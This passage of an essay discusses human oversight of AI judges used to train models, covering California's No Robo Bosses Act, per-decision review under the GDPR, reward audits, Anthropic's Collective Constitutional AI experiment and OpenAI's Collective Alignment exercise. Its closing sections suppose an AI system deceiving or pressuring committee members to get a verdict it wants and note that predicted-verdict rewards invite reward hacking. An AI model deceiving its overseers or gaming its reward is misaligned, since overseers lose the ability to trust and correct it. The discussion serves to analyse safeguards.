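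California's "No Robo Bosses Act" bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (TechRadar, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer can't use any output that the reviewer finds wrong or can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the worker about the system and name someone to contact. State officials and local prosecutors will enforce the law (ITPro, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, 2026).

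In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a system that reads timecards flags an employee as chronically absent, but the personnel file shows that the employee was on protected leave. The employer then can't use the flag. The reviewer caught the mistake by checking the personnel file, which the system hadn't considered. However, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here!* (2026), the law also lets a reviewer corroborate an output with the information it was based on. A reviewer who looked only at the same timecards might repeat the system's mistake.

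These laws govern decisions about people, such as refusing someone a loan or ending their job. Rewarding a chatbot's answer is not such a decision, so none of these provisions requires a person to check the reward. If a company later uses the trained model to screen job applicants, the laws may apply to that use.

The GDPR and the California law still show how demanding a legal standard of human involvement can be, because they apply to each decision separately. If AI judges were deciding on loans, an audit of 2% would leave the other 98% of applicants with a decision no person had reviewed, however well the audit measured the error rate. A developer who relies on audits has to argue that rewards are different because no single reward matters much to anyone, while the pattern across millions matters a great deal.

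### Public input on the standard

If the pattern matters most, people may have more influence by choosing the AI judges' principles than by rating outputs. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this in 2023, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

About 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The voting software, Polis, grouped participants with similar opinions, and the researchers favoured proposals with support across the groups. They removed duplicates, rewrote the proposals as instructions for an AI judge, and trained one model on the public principles and another on Anthropic's own.

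About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well on language and math tests, and people considered them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

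Those 38,252 votes are fewer than the 98,304 ratings a 1% audit of the Gemma run would take, yet the resulting principles could guide any number of AI verdicts. This looks like a very efficient use of scarce human attention, but voters can't check how a judge applies their principles. A sensible principle can also have bad results, as when Anthropic's early model began to reassure hostile users that they were valued. The developer still needs an audit to check whether the judge applies the principles as the voters intended.

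Public input may also have little effect on a released product. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but the company chose which of the public's principles to adopt.

OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement and changed some but not all of the passages where people disagreed with it. Because participants only advised the company, this improves input legitimacy somewhat, but much less than a vote that the company had promised to follow.

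### Could a prediction replace the committee?

If AI models become very good at predicting people, even a small human committee might seem unnecessary. A good enough model could predict how the committee would respond to a proposal, and the developer could use that prediction as feedback. On this view, if the prediction is accurate, the meeting would add nothing. Using the prediction would also be safer, because an AI system that wanted a certain verdict could deceive or pressure the real members.

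The claim about safety is only partly right. Nobody can bribe a predicted committee, but if a misleading proposal would fool the real members, an accurate prediction of their verdict would include the same mistake. Using the predicted verdict as a reward would also encourage reward hacking.

Checking that the prediction is accurate also requires real verdicts. The committee would have to decide a random sample of cases, and then new ones as the policy and the members' values changed. Prediction would reduce the number of meetings, much as AI judges reduce the number of ratings, but the committee would still have to meet sometimes.

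Suppose the prediction were perfect. A perfect forecast of an election would name the right winner, but few people would let it replace the vote, because voting authorises someone to govern and a forecast only describes how people would have voted. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly said that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. People who meet can also ask for more information, change the question or decide that they no longer want the system.

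Not every small decision needs this kind of authorisation. X uses a model to predict which draft notes its volunteers would reject, but the volunteers still decide which notes to publish. A developer could similarly use predictions to set individual rewards, as long as people choose the principles, check random cases and can end the arrangement.
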